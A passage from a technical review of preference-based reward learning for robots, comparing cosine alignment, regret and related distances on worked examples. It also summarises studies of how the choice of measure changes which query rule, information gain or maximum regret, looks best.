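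EPIC has the advantage of not depending on the environment's dynamics, whereas a STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to compute it. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because an experimenter can use the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work. Their metrics also tracked regret more closely than EPIC in randomly generated problems.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous tasks. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The distance should have been 0, but their sampled estimate was 0.90, probably because the noise in the samples added up. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. This is the expected order, so the estimates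 can help rank learned rewards, but they are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

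## When a large angular error costs nothing

The sine bound limits how much reward the robot can lose from an angular error, but even a large error may not reduce the reward at all. In the car example, Estimate B is 45° from the true weights and has zero regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. If the robot's next state is random regardless of its action, all policies earn the same reward, so even a completely wrong reward function has zero regret.

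### Regions of weights with the same best trajectory

The planner chooses Careful exactly when the weights meet the conditions in the car's version of the alignment test by Brown and colleagues. With p as the weight on progress and r as the weight on risk, these conditions reduce to 9r > 8p and 2p + r > 0. Each has a straight line as its boundary, so the weights that meet both form a wedge 74.9° wide. With more features, the wedge becomes a cone with flat sides. Regret is constant inside the cone and can jump at its sides.

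*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) uses the term "equivalence region" for a set of weights with the same best path. The car example has three such regions, one each for Careful, Fast and Detour. Steady is never the only best choice, because its features lie exactly halfway between those of Careful and Fast. The table shows the effect of turning the learned weights away from the true ones in either direction.

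| Direction of the error | Angular error | Planner's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on risk | 0° to 71.6° | Careful | 0 |
| Too much weight on risk | 71.6° to 180° | Detour | 1.5 |
| Too much weight on progress | 0° to 3.4° | Careful | 0 |
| Too much weight on progress | 3.4° to 178.4° | Fast | 1.0 |

The true weights lie close to the side of the wedge where the planner switches to Fast. In the other direction, the estimated weight on progress can be zero, as in Estimate B, or even negative. With an estimate of (−0.4, 1), which is 66.8° from the true weights, the planner still chooses Careful.

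The direction of the error therefore matters as well as its size. An estimate of (1, 0), which ignores risk, has the same 45° error as Estimate B but a regret of 1.0. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the average regret stays at 0.5 as the angular error grows from 3.4° to 71.6° and alignment falls from 0.998 to 0.316.

Regions can also differ greatly in size, which affects how quickly a robot learns. In the 2019 work, a simulated user taught a robot how to weigh travel time against rules such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. The learner kept a probability for each region and chose questions that should rule out as many likely regions as possible. It converged within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. Wilde and colleagues explain that volume removal often eliminated a large volume of weights without changing the regions' probabilities much.

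### What makes a region wide

An error in a weight has little effect if the feature hardly varies among the available trajectories. Suppose the car's third feature is closeness to other cars, counted negatively. On a nearly empty road, it lies between −0.1 and 0 for every trajectory. The true weights are (1, 1, 1) and the learner estimates (1, 1, −1), an angular error of 70.5°. With either sign, closeness changes a trajectory's reward by at most 0.1. Careful leads by 0.5 on the other two features, so it stays the best choice. But on a busier road where Fast has a closeness of −2 and the others 0, the planner would choose Fast, and the user would lose 3.0 in true reward.

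Sometimes each feature varies but a combination of them does not. In the serving task from Wilde and colleagues' work on scale feedback, three of the eight features record whether the robot brings orange juice, water or milk. If every trajectory serves exactly one drink, these three features always add up to 1, so adding the same number to all three weights changes no comparison. A user with drink weights (1, 0, 0) and a learner with (0, −1, −1) agree on every choice, although the angle between these vectors is 90°. The user's answers cannot correct this error, but it is harmless as long as the robot serves one drink at a time.

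If one trajectory is better on every feature, only the signs of the weights matter. Careful makes more progress than Detour and takes less risk, so any estimate with positive weights would choose Careful if these were the only options. If the user values four features equally, an estimate that puts nearly all its weight on one of them has an angular error of almost 60°, but it can still choose a trajectory that is best on all four. This may explain some of what Wilde and Alonso-Mora call simple instances, in which most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 led to close to the best attainable reward.

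A planner with few distinct outputs also has wide regions of weights that lead to the same output. The mobile robot in the 2020 paper on maximum regret by Wilde and colleagues has 19 weights, one for travel time and 18 for areas that a user marked as desirable or undesirable. Sampling weights gave only 5 to 32 different best paths, depending on the start and goal. If there are five possible best paths, two weight vectors drawn independently from the same distribution have at least a one in five chance of leading to the same one. But two random directions in 19 dimensions are usually close to 90° apart, so a random guess could have zero regret fairly often while its alignment is near 0.

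Obstacles can have a similar effect even if the robot can move continuously. Suppose a robot has to get around a pillar, and the user dislikes each metre of path as much as each metre spent near people.

| Tightest path | Length | Distance spent near people | True reward with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the pillar | 12 m | 0 m | −12 |
| Right of the pillar | 10 m | 4 m | −14 |

Leaving more room around the pillar would make the robot's path longer without keeping it farther from people, so the planner returns one of the two tightest paths as long as length has a positive weight. The robot goes left whenever the weight on people is more than half the weight on length. An estimate of (0.1, 1) has an angular error of 39° but still sends the robot left, so no true reward is lost. An estimate of (1, 0.4) has an error of only 23° but sends the robot right, which lowers the true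 reward by 2.

### Clusters in a driving simulator

Wilde and colleagues showed such flat regions in the simulated driving task, where the car can steer and accelerate continuously. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and computed two errors for each. The weight error, ½(1 − cos θ), was spread evenly. The path error, which compares the planned path's true cost with the best path's, took nearly discrete values. Large groups of different weights therefore led to paths that were almost equally good, or equally bad, for the user.

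The planner may have contributed to this result. If the researchers used their table of stored paths for the 3,000 vectors, as they did in their learning experiments, many vectors could have led to the same stored path even where slightly different paths would have been better. But the car example and the pillar show that clusters can form without such a table.

Because path errors also cluster at positive values, a robot can reduce its angular error over several queries without driving any better, then improve suddenly when its weights cross into another region.

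In the scale feedback experiments, large errors in the learned weights caused almost no loss of reward. Wilde and colleagues ran 284 simulations for each method on a driving task with ten features. After 20 slider questions chosen by the maximum-regret rule, the average alignment was only 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41°, but the average relative reward was 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average relative reward had been 0.52 before the first question, so wrong weights could substantially reduce reward in this task, but the errors that remained after 20 questions mostly did not.

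### When the best option disappears

Estimate B's error can become harmful when just one route is closed. If roadworks rule out Careful, the best remaining trajectory is Steady, with a true reward of 1.0.

| Options | Estimate | Planner's choice | Regret | Share of attainable reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | A | Fast | 1.0 | 67% |
| All four | B | Careful | 0 | 0% |
| Without Careful | A | Fast | 0.5 | 50% |
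| Without Careful | B | Detour | 1.0 | 100% |

Estimate B gives progress zero weight, so the planner always chooses the least risky trajectory. This is the user's favourite only when Careful is available.

Closing a different route would not have revealed the problem, because a robot using Estimate B still chooses Careful whenever it is available. If each of the four trajectories is equally likely to be closed, the average regret is 0.25 for Estimate B and 0.75 for Estimate A. An experimenter who closed one trajectory at random would have a three-in-four chance of missing B's error.

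The second theorem of Wilde and Alonso-Mora allows for such failures even after a nearly perfect relative reward in training. One can prove it by constructing a test instance in which the relative reward is close to 0:

1. Take any estimate that is not an exact positive multiple of the true weights. As before, some feature difference δ then has w* · δ > 0 and ŵ · δ < 0.
2. Build a test instance with two trajectories. Give the worse one a small positive true reward ε. Obtain the features of the better one by adding a positive multiple of δ, chosen so that its true reward is 1.
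3. The planner picks the worse trajectory because the learned weights penalise δ. The relative reward is ε, which can be as close to 0 as one likes.

For Estimate B, δ can be (2, −1), which is worth 1 to the user and −1 under the learned weights. With ε = 0.01, the worse trajectory makes 0.01 units of progress at no risk, and the better one makes 1.99 units of progress with 0.99 units of risk. The planner picks the worse trajectory, so the user gets 1% of the attainable reward.

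The proof doesn't use the training instance, so no training score can rule out such a test. But it assumes that the test instance can contain trajectories with any features, and a real road might not allow such a pair of trajectories. The theorem shows what can happen, not how often, and in experiments the transfer from training to test instances varies between tasks.

Gleave and colleagues give one example in which the best state becomes unreachable, and another in which behaviour changes although every option is still available. In the second, a grid of nine cells, the reward functions Path and Cliff have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff is to take the top row instead of the middle one, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a reward of −4. A test on the grid without slipping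 could therefore wrongly suggest that the two reward functions are equivalent.

Training a new policy can also expose an error in the reward. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy on it. The policies trained alongside the two rewards earned true rewards of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took but not for the steps the new policies took.

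### When zero regret is enough

When the learned weights give zero regret, their angular error doesn't matter as long as the robot keeps doing the same task for the same user, with the same options and the same planner. A cart that carries parts between two fixed stations in an unchanging hall may be an example. For that job, weights with a 45° error are as good as the true ones, and asking more questions would waste the user's time.

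The result is much weaker evidence if the start, goal or surroundings can change. This is especially true for the mobile robot with 18 marked areas, because its features are tied to particular places. If no good route between the training start and goal crosses a certain area, the learner can badly misjudge how much the user dislikes that area without choosing a worse route. With a new goal, the robot may then drive straight through it.

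Testing several different instances narrows the range of errors that can go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues note that an agent's weights are safe for a whole set of environments if they meet the conditions for each one. In the car example, the weights with zero regret fill a wedge 74.9° wide when all four trajectories are available. To also have zero regret when Careful is removed, the weights must rank Steady above Detour, which requires 5p > 4r. This shrinks the wedge to 9.7°, and every estimate in it is within 6.3° of the true weights. Zero regret in both instances is therefore evidence of a small angular error. Another instance with the same best option and the same close competitors might not narrow the range any further.

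Varied instances can help during learning too. The method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* designs new environments as well as trajectories to show the user. In a grid world and in navigation on real street maps, the rewards it learned generalised well to different environments.

When designing new instances or planning in them is impractical, measuring ranking agreement may reveal errors in how the learned reward orders the options below the top choice. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient partly for this reason.

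In the flat regions, many weight vectors earn the same reward in training. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing the one that does best in the worst test instance, but they leave this idea for future work.

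## How closely the measures track each other in experiments

An estimate of the reward weights can have high alignment and high regret, or low alignment and low regret. Constructed examples show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary robot tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured the relationship between alignment and true reward in three tasks. Estimates with higher alignment tended to earn more true reward, but the relationship was weak on average and varied greatly between users and instances.

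### Alignment against relative reward

The tasks were:

- **Dubins**, in which a mobile robot drives at constant speed. The three features are path length, jerk and closeness to people.
- **Driver**, the common driving simulator, with four features for speed, lane, heading and closeness to another car.
- **Server**, in which a robot arm serves drinks. Eight features describe which drink it brings and how it moves over a plate and a stove.

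For each task, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 weight vectors, sampling each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. They picked users from this set and treated all 100 vectors as estimates of each user's weights, without running a learner. For each user in each instance, they correlated alignment with relative reward over the 100 estimates. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of user and instance.

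Two correlation coefficients measure how closely alignment and reward track each other. Pearson's is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's uses only ranks, so it is 1 whenever higher alignment always means higher reward, even if the points lie on a curve.

| Task | Coefficient | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | Pearson | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.96 |
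| Dubins | Spearman | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 | −0.36 | 0.97 |
| Driver | Pearson | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.39 | 0.96 |
| Driver | Spearman | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| Server | Pearson | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Server | Spearman | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.85 |

Averaged over all combinations, a linear fit on alignment explains about 25% of the variance in relative reward in Dubins, 30% in Driver and 23% in Server. The share explained is the square of the Pearson correlation, and the average of that square is the squared mean correlation plus the squared standard deviation.

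The spread matters at least as much as the mean. For some users and instances, alignment almost determined the reward, while for others the better-aligned estimates tended to earn less. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe four patterns in their plots. In some plots, reward rises roughly in line with alignment, as it did for two of the five plotted Driver users in four of the five instances. In simple instances, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earn close to the best reward. In other plots, reward stays low until alignment is very high, and the rest have little or no structure.

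The third pattern includes the Dubins user mentioned earlier, whose normalised relative reward was below 0.25 at an alignment of about 0.95. In this task, an alignment of 0.95 does not by itself suggest that a learner has nearly finished, because about 30% of random estimates with positive weights reach it when the user weights the three features equally. Only 2.5% would reach it if weights could also be negative and all directions were equally likely.

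### Predicting reward in a new instance

Alignment is the same in every instance, so the correlations above also indicate how well it predicts reward in an instance the robot has not seen. To test how well relative reward predicts this, Wilde and Alonso-Mora correlated relative reward in one training instance with relative reward in other instances.

| Task | Coefficient | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
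|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | Pearson | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.97 |
| Dubins | Spearman | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.55 | 0.97 |
| Driver | Pearson | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.57 | 0.90 |
| Driver | Spearman | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Server | Pearson | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.26 | −0.21 | 1.00 |
| Server | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

They conclude that training reward is an unreliable guide in Dubins and Driver and a better one in Server. That seems too harsh for Driver, where the mean Spearman correlation was 0.76 for training reward and only 0.56 for alignment. The order of the estimates there mostly carried over to new instances, even though the amounts of reward did not. Training reward also had a much higher correlation than alignment in Server, and the two were about equal in Dubins.

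Some of the low Pearson correlations may be harmless. In two of the plotted Driver instances, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users. In such cases, the correlation depends on tiny differences in reward, so it can be low even though no estimate performs badly.

Wilde and colleagues found much stronger transfer in their 2020 paper on the maximum-regret rule. They generated 40 users and 200 estimates for each user. In Driver, they trained on one scenario and made five test scenarios by changing the other car's initial state. They also tested Extended Driver, which adds features such as distance travelled and maximum acceleration, and Mobile, the mobile robot task with 18 marked areas. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each of two training scores and the path error in the test scenarios.

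| Task | Path error in training | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile | no correlation | no correlation |

Wilde and colleagues attribute the Mobile result to Mobile's local features, because a training route contains little information about areas it doesn't cross. Weight error covers every area, but it probably failed for a related reason, which is that it counts all areas equally, whether or not they matter for the new route. Random estimates of Mobile's 19 weights are also mostly close to 90° from the true ones, so weight error varies little, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

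### Why the Driver results differ

In Driver, the correlation between training and test behaviour is higher in the 2020 study (0.92, compared with 0.48), but the correlation between weights and behaviour is lower (0.28, compared with 0.45). A difference in how the researchers computed the correlations could produce both gaps.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed a correlation for each user and then averaged them. The 2020 paper gives one coefficient per task, apparently pooled over all users. If some users lose a lot of reward with almost any estimate while others lose little, pooling raises the correlation between training and test losses, because the same users have high losses in both. But it lowers the correlation with weight error if weight errors are spread in the same way for every user, because they then can't explain why some users lose more than others.

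Let k be the variance of the users' average losses divided by the variance of the losses within one user, and let r be the correlation within one user. If each user's average loss is the same in training and testing, then

pooled correlation of training and test losses = (r + k) / (1 + k)

pooled correlation of weight error and loss = r / √(1 + k)

The table starts from the per-user Driver correlations of Wilde and Alonso-Mora and increases k.

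| k | Training and test losses | Weight error and loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

With k = 1.6, pooling reproduces the 2020 figure for weight error and closes almost three quarters of the gap for path error. Users could plausibly differ this much because path error is a ratio to the best attainable cost, which may be close to zero for some users. But no single value of k reproduces both figures, so pooling is probably not the whole explanation.

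The weights also came from different distributions. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues drew users' weights from the unit sphere, which includes reversed preferences. If some estimates were reversed too, they would probably do badly no matter where the other car starts, so their training error would predict their test error well. When all weights are positive, estimates differ in how they balance the features, and whether a particular imbalance matters depends more on the instance.

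The instances may have differed less in 2020, when only the other car's initial state changed. Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated their instances randomly. In Server they used trajectories that an earlier team had generated on a real robot, and the median correlation of 0.91 suggests that its instances gave most users much the same choice.

Computing both per-user and pooled correlations from the same estimates would show how much each cause contributes. The per-user correlation is more relevant when comparing learning methods on the same simulated users, because a user who is hard to please affects every method.

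### How far random estimates represent learned ones

Late in training, a learner's estimates are usually closer to the true weights than random estimates are, and their remaining errors don't point in random directions, because the user's answers have already corrected many of the errors that affect choices. In the scale feedback experiments, for example, learned weights with an average alignment of only 0.75 achieved almost all the attainable reward. Random estimates with the same alignment would probably do worse. The correlation for learned estimates could therefore be stronger or weaker than 0.45.

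Estimates near the true weights can also produce reliable behaviour even when the correlation between angle and regret over all angles is low. In the car example, every estimate within 3.4° of the true weights has zero regret. Between 3.4° and 71.6°, average regret is constant if errors in both directions are equally likely, so the correlation over this range is zero.

The 2020 study found such a safe zone in Driver, where test error was zero for weight errors up to 0.01 (an alignment of at least 0.98, or an angular error of at most 11.5°). This supports using alignment as a sign of convergence in that task, but the result may rest on few estimates. If the 8,000 estimates were spread evenly over all directions in four dimensions, only about 14 would have been that close.

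How much weight error is safe also depends on the task. In the earlier Dubins example, estimates L and M have weight errors just under 0.01, but each loses reward in at least one instance, with losses of up to 8%. In the car example, a weight error as small as 0.0009 changes the planner's choice.

Restricting the weights to positive values also tends to reduce the correlation, because it raises the chance level of alignment and narrows the range of alignment values. Including estimates that reverse the user's preferences would probably increase the correlation, since such estimates rarely lead to good behaviour, but the higher correlation would be of little use for judging the estimates a competent learner produces.

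### Evidence from later studies

No later study seems to have repeated the per-user correlations in robot tasks, but several have reported more than one score for learned weights or rewards.

*Improving through Interaction* compares three ways of choosing queries in eight settings. In each setting, the methods rank in the same order by average alignment as by average regret. Four settings use an artificial task with 4 to 32 features and a feature space that the paper describes as a unit ball. Agreement is unsurprising there because the task resembles the earlier disc example, in which regret depends only on the angle. Agreement is more informative in the other four settings, which use previously collected examples of a lunar lander, a car, a robot's face and a robot's voice.

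These are averages over users and rounds of questioning, so they can hide disagreement between the measures on individual estimates. The same alignment also didn't correspond to the same regret across tasks. One method had almost the same regret in driving (0.032) and voice design (0.033), but its alignment was 0.928 in driving and 0.815 in voice design. Another method's alignment in voice design was only slightly lower, at 0.801, but its regret was 0.082, with a standard error of 0.026.

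An earlier paper on the same method, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), reports regret "as a secondary metric for alignment". The per-user correlations do not support treating regret as another measure of alignment.

Agents can also behave as intended with inaccurate learned weights. In one experiment in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents travel through a road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Over 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned policies produced nearly the same average amounts of all three values as the original policies, even though some learned weights differed from the original ones. The paper attributes this to some values rising and falling together on the same road segments, so different weights can explain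 the same observations.

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, though in small abstract problems rather than robot tasks. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and tested how well 223 measures correlated with regret over 49,152 pairs of reward functions.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same norms as EPIC and DARD | 0.856 |
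| STARC, with sums of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical rewards, with norms based on the largest value | 0.052 |

Since a STARC distance is closely related to an angle, these results suggest that an angle can track regret well once it excludes differences that don't affect behaviour. Using the raw angle between weight vectors may therefore explain some of the weaker tracking in the robot tasks. Repeating the robot study with the cosine weighted by the features' covariance would test this. But the figures are not directly comparable with 0.45, because Skalse and colleagues pooled all pairs, and losses in their random environments may grow more gradually than with a planner that has only a few good paths.

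Ranking agreement does not always track behaviour closely either. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) scored learned rewards by how well they ordered held-out demonstrations, then trained agents on those rewards. Two methods ranked the demonstrations better than two others, but their agents did far worse. The paper suggests that a reward can correlate strongly with the true one and still be wrong in a small, critical set of states. Agent training can also fail, so the learned rewards may not explain the whole gap.

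Mirenzi and Admoni recorded both alignment and regret in a study with 101 participants who taught a simulated learner or robot a known reward.

The regret score averages the losses from planning with each weight vector in the learner's belief, so it also reflects the learner's remaining uncertainty. Correlating the two scores across participants would extend the comparison to estimates learned from real people's teaching.

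## How the choice of measure changes which learning method looks best

Researchers use these scores mainly to compare learning methods, so a weak correlation between two scores matters little if both rank the methods the same way, as alignment and regret did in all eight settings of *Improving through Interaction*. In several other studies, the ranking depends on the score. Most of these reversals are between information gain, which picks queries to learn the weights, and maximum regret, which picks them to learn the behaviour.

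### A reversal in the car example

Suppose the learner knows that the risk weight is 1 and gives equal probability to four progress weights: 0 (Estimate B), 0.5, 1 (the original user) and 1.2 (Estimate A). The user makes no mistakes, and the robot can ask one question.

Under information gain, the robot asks about Steady and Detour. Users with a progress weight of 0 or 0.5 pick Detour and the other two pick Steady, so the answer rules out half of the candidates and gives one bit of information. Under maximum regret, the robot compares only trajectories that are best for some candidate. Careful is best for the three lower weights and Fast is best for 1.2, so the robot asks about Careful and Fast. That answer gives only 0.81 bits on average, because three of the four candidates lead to the same answer.

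The robot then plans with the mean of the remaining candidates. Averaged over four users, one for each candidate weight, the results are:

| | Information gain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Steady or Detour | Careful or Fast |
| Information in the answer | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Mean alignment | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Mean regret | 0.15 | 0 |

Information gain gives better alignment, while maximum regret gives lower regret. If the user answers "Steady", the robot has narrowed the progress weight to 1 or 1.2 but hasn't determined whether the user's favourite is Careful or Fast. It plans with 1.1 and chooses Careful, which gives a user with a weight of 1.2 a reward 0.6 lower than Fast would. The question about Careful and Fast leaves more uncertainty about the weight but settles what the car should do.

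A second question under information gain would remove the remaining regret. The two rules would then tie on regret, but information gain would still be ahead on alignment. Which rule looks better therefore depends on when the experimenter stops asking questions as well as on which score is used.

### Weight error against path error

Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules in the three tasks of their 2020 paper on maximum regret, with 200 trials of ten queries in each task. They scored every trial by weight error and by path error (the relative extra cost of the robot's path).

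| Task | Weight error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower for information gain | Lower for maximum regret between queries 2 and 8, slightly lower for information gain in the last two |
| Extended Driver | Little progress under either rule | Lower for information gain at first, but its median is still about 0.05 at query 10; close to 0 for maximum regret by query 8 |
| Mobile | Equally poor | Near 0 in almost all trials after 5 queries for maximum regret; mean still about 0.15 at query 8 for information gain |

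In Driver, an experimenter who looked only at the weights would prefer information gain, although the two rules led to about equally good driving. In Mobile, the rules did not differ in weight error but differed greatly in path error. Information gain's median path error was 0 at query 8, so at least half of the trials had found a best path. Since the mean was 0.15, the other trials must have averaged at least 0.30, which is a path cost at least 30% above the minimum. Maximum regret also had a few bad trials, which kept its mean at about 0.05 after five queries.

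Wilde and colleagues attribute these results to how each rule chooses queries. Information gain selects queries whose answers reduce uncertainty about the weights, whether or not the remaining candidate weights lead to different paths. Each of Mobile's 18 marked areas has its own weight, and narrowing down that weight counts as information gain even if no plausible value would change the robot's route. Maximum regret compares two paths only if mistaking one for the other would give a much worse result, so it doesn't use queries to learn about such areas.

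Mobile's weights stayed so uncertain partly because ten answers carry at most ten bits. The users' weights came from the unit sphere, where each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signs of 19 weights alone amount to 19 bits. No query rule could have learned all the signs in ten queries. But the sampled weights led to at most 32 different best paths for a given start and goal, and five error-free answers are enough in principle to identify one path among 32.

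The two rules also chose from different pools of queries in the driving tasks. Information gain had 500,000 pairs of random paths, and maximum regret had 40,000 pairs of paths that were each optimal for some weights. Wilde and colleagues report that the driving results did not change when information gain used optimal paths too, so the different pools probably don't explain them. In Mobile, information gain performed very poorly with random paths, so the researchers gave both rules the same optimal paths. Keeping the random paths would have exaggerated the advantage of maximum regret.

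They also measured how easy the questions were to answer, using the probability that the simulated user picks the better path. In Driver, this averaged 0.94 for maximum regret and 0.84 for information gain, although ease of answering was one of the original arguments for information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules in Mobile. Maximum regret picks paths that differ greatly in cost, which makes the better one easier to recognise.

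### Answers on a slider

In their work on scale feedback, Wilde and colleagues compared two kinds of answer and several query rules. The simulated users either moved a slider to show how much they preferred one trajectory, or picked one of three options (the first trajectory, the second, or "about equal"). The main experiment used the ten-feature driving task and combined 71 sets of true weights with four levels of slider sensitivity, giving the 284 runs per method mentioned earlier.

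| Answers | Query rule | Alignment after 5 queries | Alignment after 20 | Relative reward after 5 queries | Relative reward after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Information gain | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Slider | Maximum regret | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Slider | Random | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Three options | Information gain | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Three options | Maximum regret | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
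| Three options | Random | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

After five queries, information gain does best on alignment and maximum regret does best on relative reward, for both kinds of answer. The gaps are small compared with the differences between users, but the same reversal appears in both halves of the table, which suggests that it isn't due to chance.

After 20 slider questions, relative reward no longer separates the rules. Even random questions reach 0.99, so an experimenter who cared only about this driving task would have little reason to prefer any rule. Alignment still shows a large gap, 0.90 for information gain and 0.75 for maximum regret. Maximum regret had already reached a relative reward of 0.99 after ten questions, and its alignment rose only from 0.71 to 0.75 over the next ten. (The paper's text gives final alignments of 0.86 for information gain, 0.76 for maximum regret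 and 0.75 for random questions. The order of the last two is therefore uncertain.)

The choice of score doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion from these simulations, because slider answers beat the three options on both scores under every query rule.

A third score, log-likelihood on held-out answers, changes the order of the query rules again. In further simulations with 160 runs, information gain scored best, random questions second and maximum regret last. Wilde and colleagues explain that maximum regret gathers information mostly about near-optimal trajectories, whereas the held-out queries were random and many compared poor trajectories. When they made the simulated answers noisier, the three rules scored almost the same. A very noisy user might put the slider almost anywhere, so the score hardly penalises a wrong prediction.

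In two user studies, participants taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink by answering ten questions for each method. The scores were the log-likelihood of ten further slider answers and the participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of the trajectory that each learned model ranked highest.

| Study | Method | Log-likelihood | Rating of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
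| 18 people | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Three options, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people | Three options, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

With random questions, the slider led to much better predictions than the three options but slightly lower ratings. The difference in predictions, measured by log-likelihood, was highly significant, but the difference in ratings was not, so this is weak evidence that the two measures favor different methods. The result does show that a clear gain in prediction need not produce a trajectory that people like noticeably more. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a good trajectory in this task. If so, the models that predict better would have an advantage only in comparing trajectories that the robot would never choose.

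If the reported log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, a model that gave each of the slider's 21 positions the same probability would score −30.4. Only the slider with information gain would beat that score, and only narrowly.

Testing on slider answers could favour models trained on slider answers, so the researchers rescored the first study on a mixture of both kinds of answer. Both slider methods still predicted significantly better than the three options. Neither study included maximum regret, so the evidence for the reversal between maximum regret and information gain comes from simulated users.

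### Building the measure into the query rule

If different scores favour different query rules, an experimenter could choose the score first and derive the rule from it. Ellis and colleagues do this with a function f(w, w′), which is higher the more alike two weight vectors are in the respect that matters to the experimenter. The robot picks the query Q with the highest value of

Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) × P(q | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w″)]

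The sum runs over the possible answers q, and w, w′ and w″ are independent draws from the learner's current belief. Since the true weights are unknown, one draw stands in for the truth and another for the estimate. Multiplying by the two choice probabilities gives more influence to pairs of draws that both make the answer likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the answer makes each term equal to the probability of that answer times the expected similarity after receiving it. The formula therefore gives the expected similarity between the estimate and the truth after one more answer.

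In the car example with four candidate weights, if f is the cosine, the question about Steady and Detour scores 0.973 and the question about Careful and Fast scores 0.925. The robot therefore asks about Steady and Detour, as it would under information gain. If f is negative regret, the two questions score −0.2 and 0, so the robot asks about Careful and Fast.

The formula needs samples only from the current belief, whereas a direct calculation would need new samples for every possible answer to every possible query. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to w. This f rewards a concentrated belief, regardless of whether the remaining weight vectors produce different behaviour.

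Like most query rules, the formula picks each question without planning for later ones. Ellis and colleagues prove that choosing questions this way achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible improvement if the objective meets certain conditions, including a form of diminishing returns. They do not show that the measures in their experiments meet these conditions.

Those measures were log-likelihood, the distance between ρ-projections, and EPIC distance. None of them needs a planner, unlike the maximum-regret rule, which requires the best trajectory for each sampled weight vector. In every experiment, the learner asked about trajectories in one setting, and the researchers scored it in another:

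- **Synthetic test.** Each trajectory is a list of 15 random features, and the reward is a weighted sum. In the source setting, all features follow a standard normal distribution. In the target setting, ten of them are always close to −1 or 1. Over 50 random seeds, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection variants both beat information gain on both scores, and each variant was best on its own score.
- **Assistive Gym.** In this simulator, a robot arm has to bring a spoon to the right position to feed a patient. The user compares movements of one model of arm, and the learned reward is for another. The learner estimates the target position, and the reward is the negative distance to it, so it is not a weighted sum. Over 100 seeds, all three variants beat information gain on all three scores.
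- **Text.** The learner compares comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and the researchers score it on a forum about philosophy. The features include readability, sentiment and relevance, and 50 random weight vectors represent different views of good writing. Both variants tested beat information gain. The log-likelihood variant ended up best on the ρ-projection score too, although it had not been ahead early in training.

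These results support choosing queries with the final use in mind, but they don't show that information gain is worse in general. Ellis and colleagues scored the methods on the same measures that the new variants optimise, and they didn't report cosine alignment or regret.

The variants also computed f on trajectories from the target setting, while information gain used no knowledge of that setting. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this knowledge rather than from the choice of measure. Running the same variants with f computed only on source trajectories would separate the two effects.

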